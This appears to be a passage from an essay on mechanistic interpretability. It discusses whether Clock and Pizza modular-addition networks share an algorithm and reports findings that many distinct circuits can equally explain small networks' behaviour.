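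Other researchers dispute that the two networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, looking at whole groups of neurons instead of single ones. They found that the neurons' inputs formed the same flat disc in both networks, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that both networks add the two points as vectors, and that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm despite low-level differences.

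The measured differences between the networks remain, so part of the dispute is over how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms. Someone testing a motif needs to say before the experiment whether "the same mechanism" means the same variables, the same sequence of operations or the same components. Planted pathways like those of Liu and Chen may be a better test case, because the researcher builds the difference and knows exactly where it is.

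### Several explanations can fit one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test, others might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check all the possibilities. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as a sequence of logical operations in 536 ways on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms by looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

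As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

If 85 circuits explain one behaviour, separate searches on fast and slow prompts may return different circuits even when the model does the same thing in both. Low overlap between the circuits is therefore poor evidence that the mechanisms differ. Transferring a circuit from one segment to the other avoids this problem because it only requires one circuit to explain both. But a successful transfer doesn't show that the circuit is the correct explanation.

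Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic one that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets us control it. On this view, a motif is useful if patching activations between its occurrences has the predicted effects on new prompts, even if the model's exact algorithm stays unknown. This seems reasonable for steering a model or sorting its behaviour into types. It is less satisfying if we want to know whether the model would still treat the two segments alike in an unfamiliar situation, where explanations that agree on the tested prompts may make different predictions.

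Another reply is to set stricter standards. One could require an explanation to account for every part of the network, with a causal reason for each component it leaves out, or to pass several independent kinds of test. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because many explanations were equally simple.

The problem could also be smaller in language models than in these toy networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical operations, the number of explanations fell as the number of operations rose from one to four. A language model performs very many tasks with the same neurons, which might rule out many alternative explanations. But they found no further significant change beyond four operations, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to demonstrate it.
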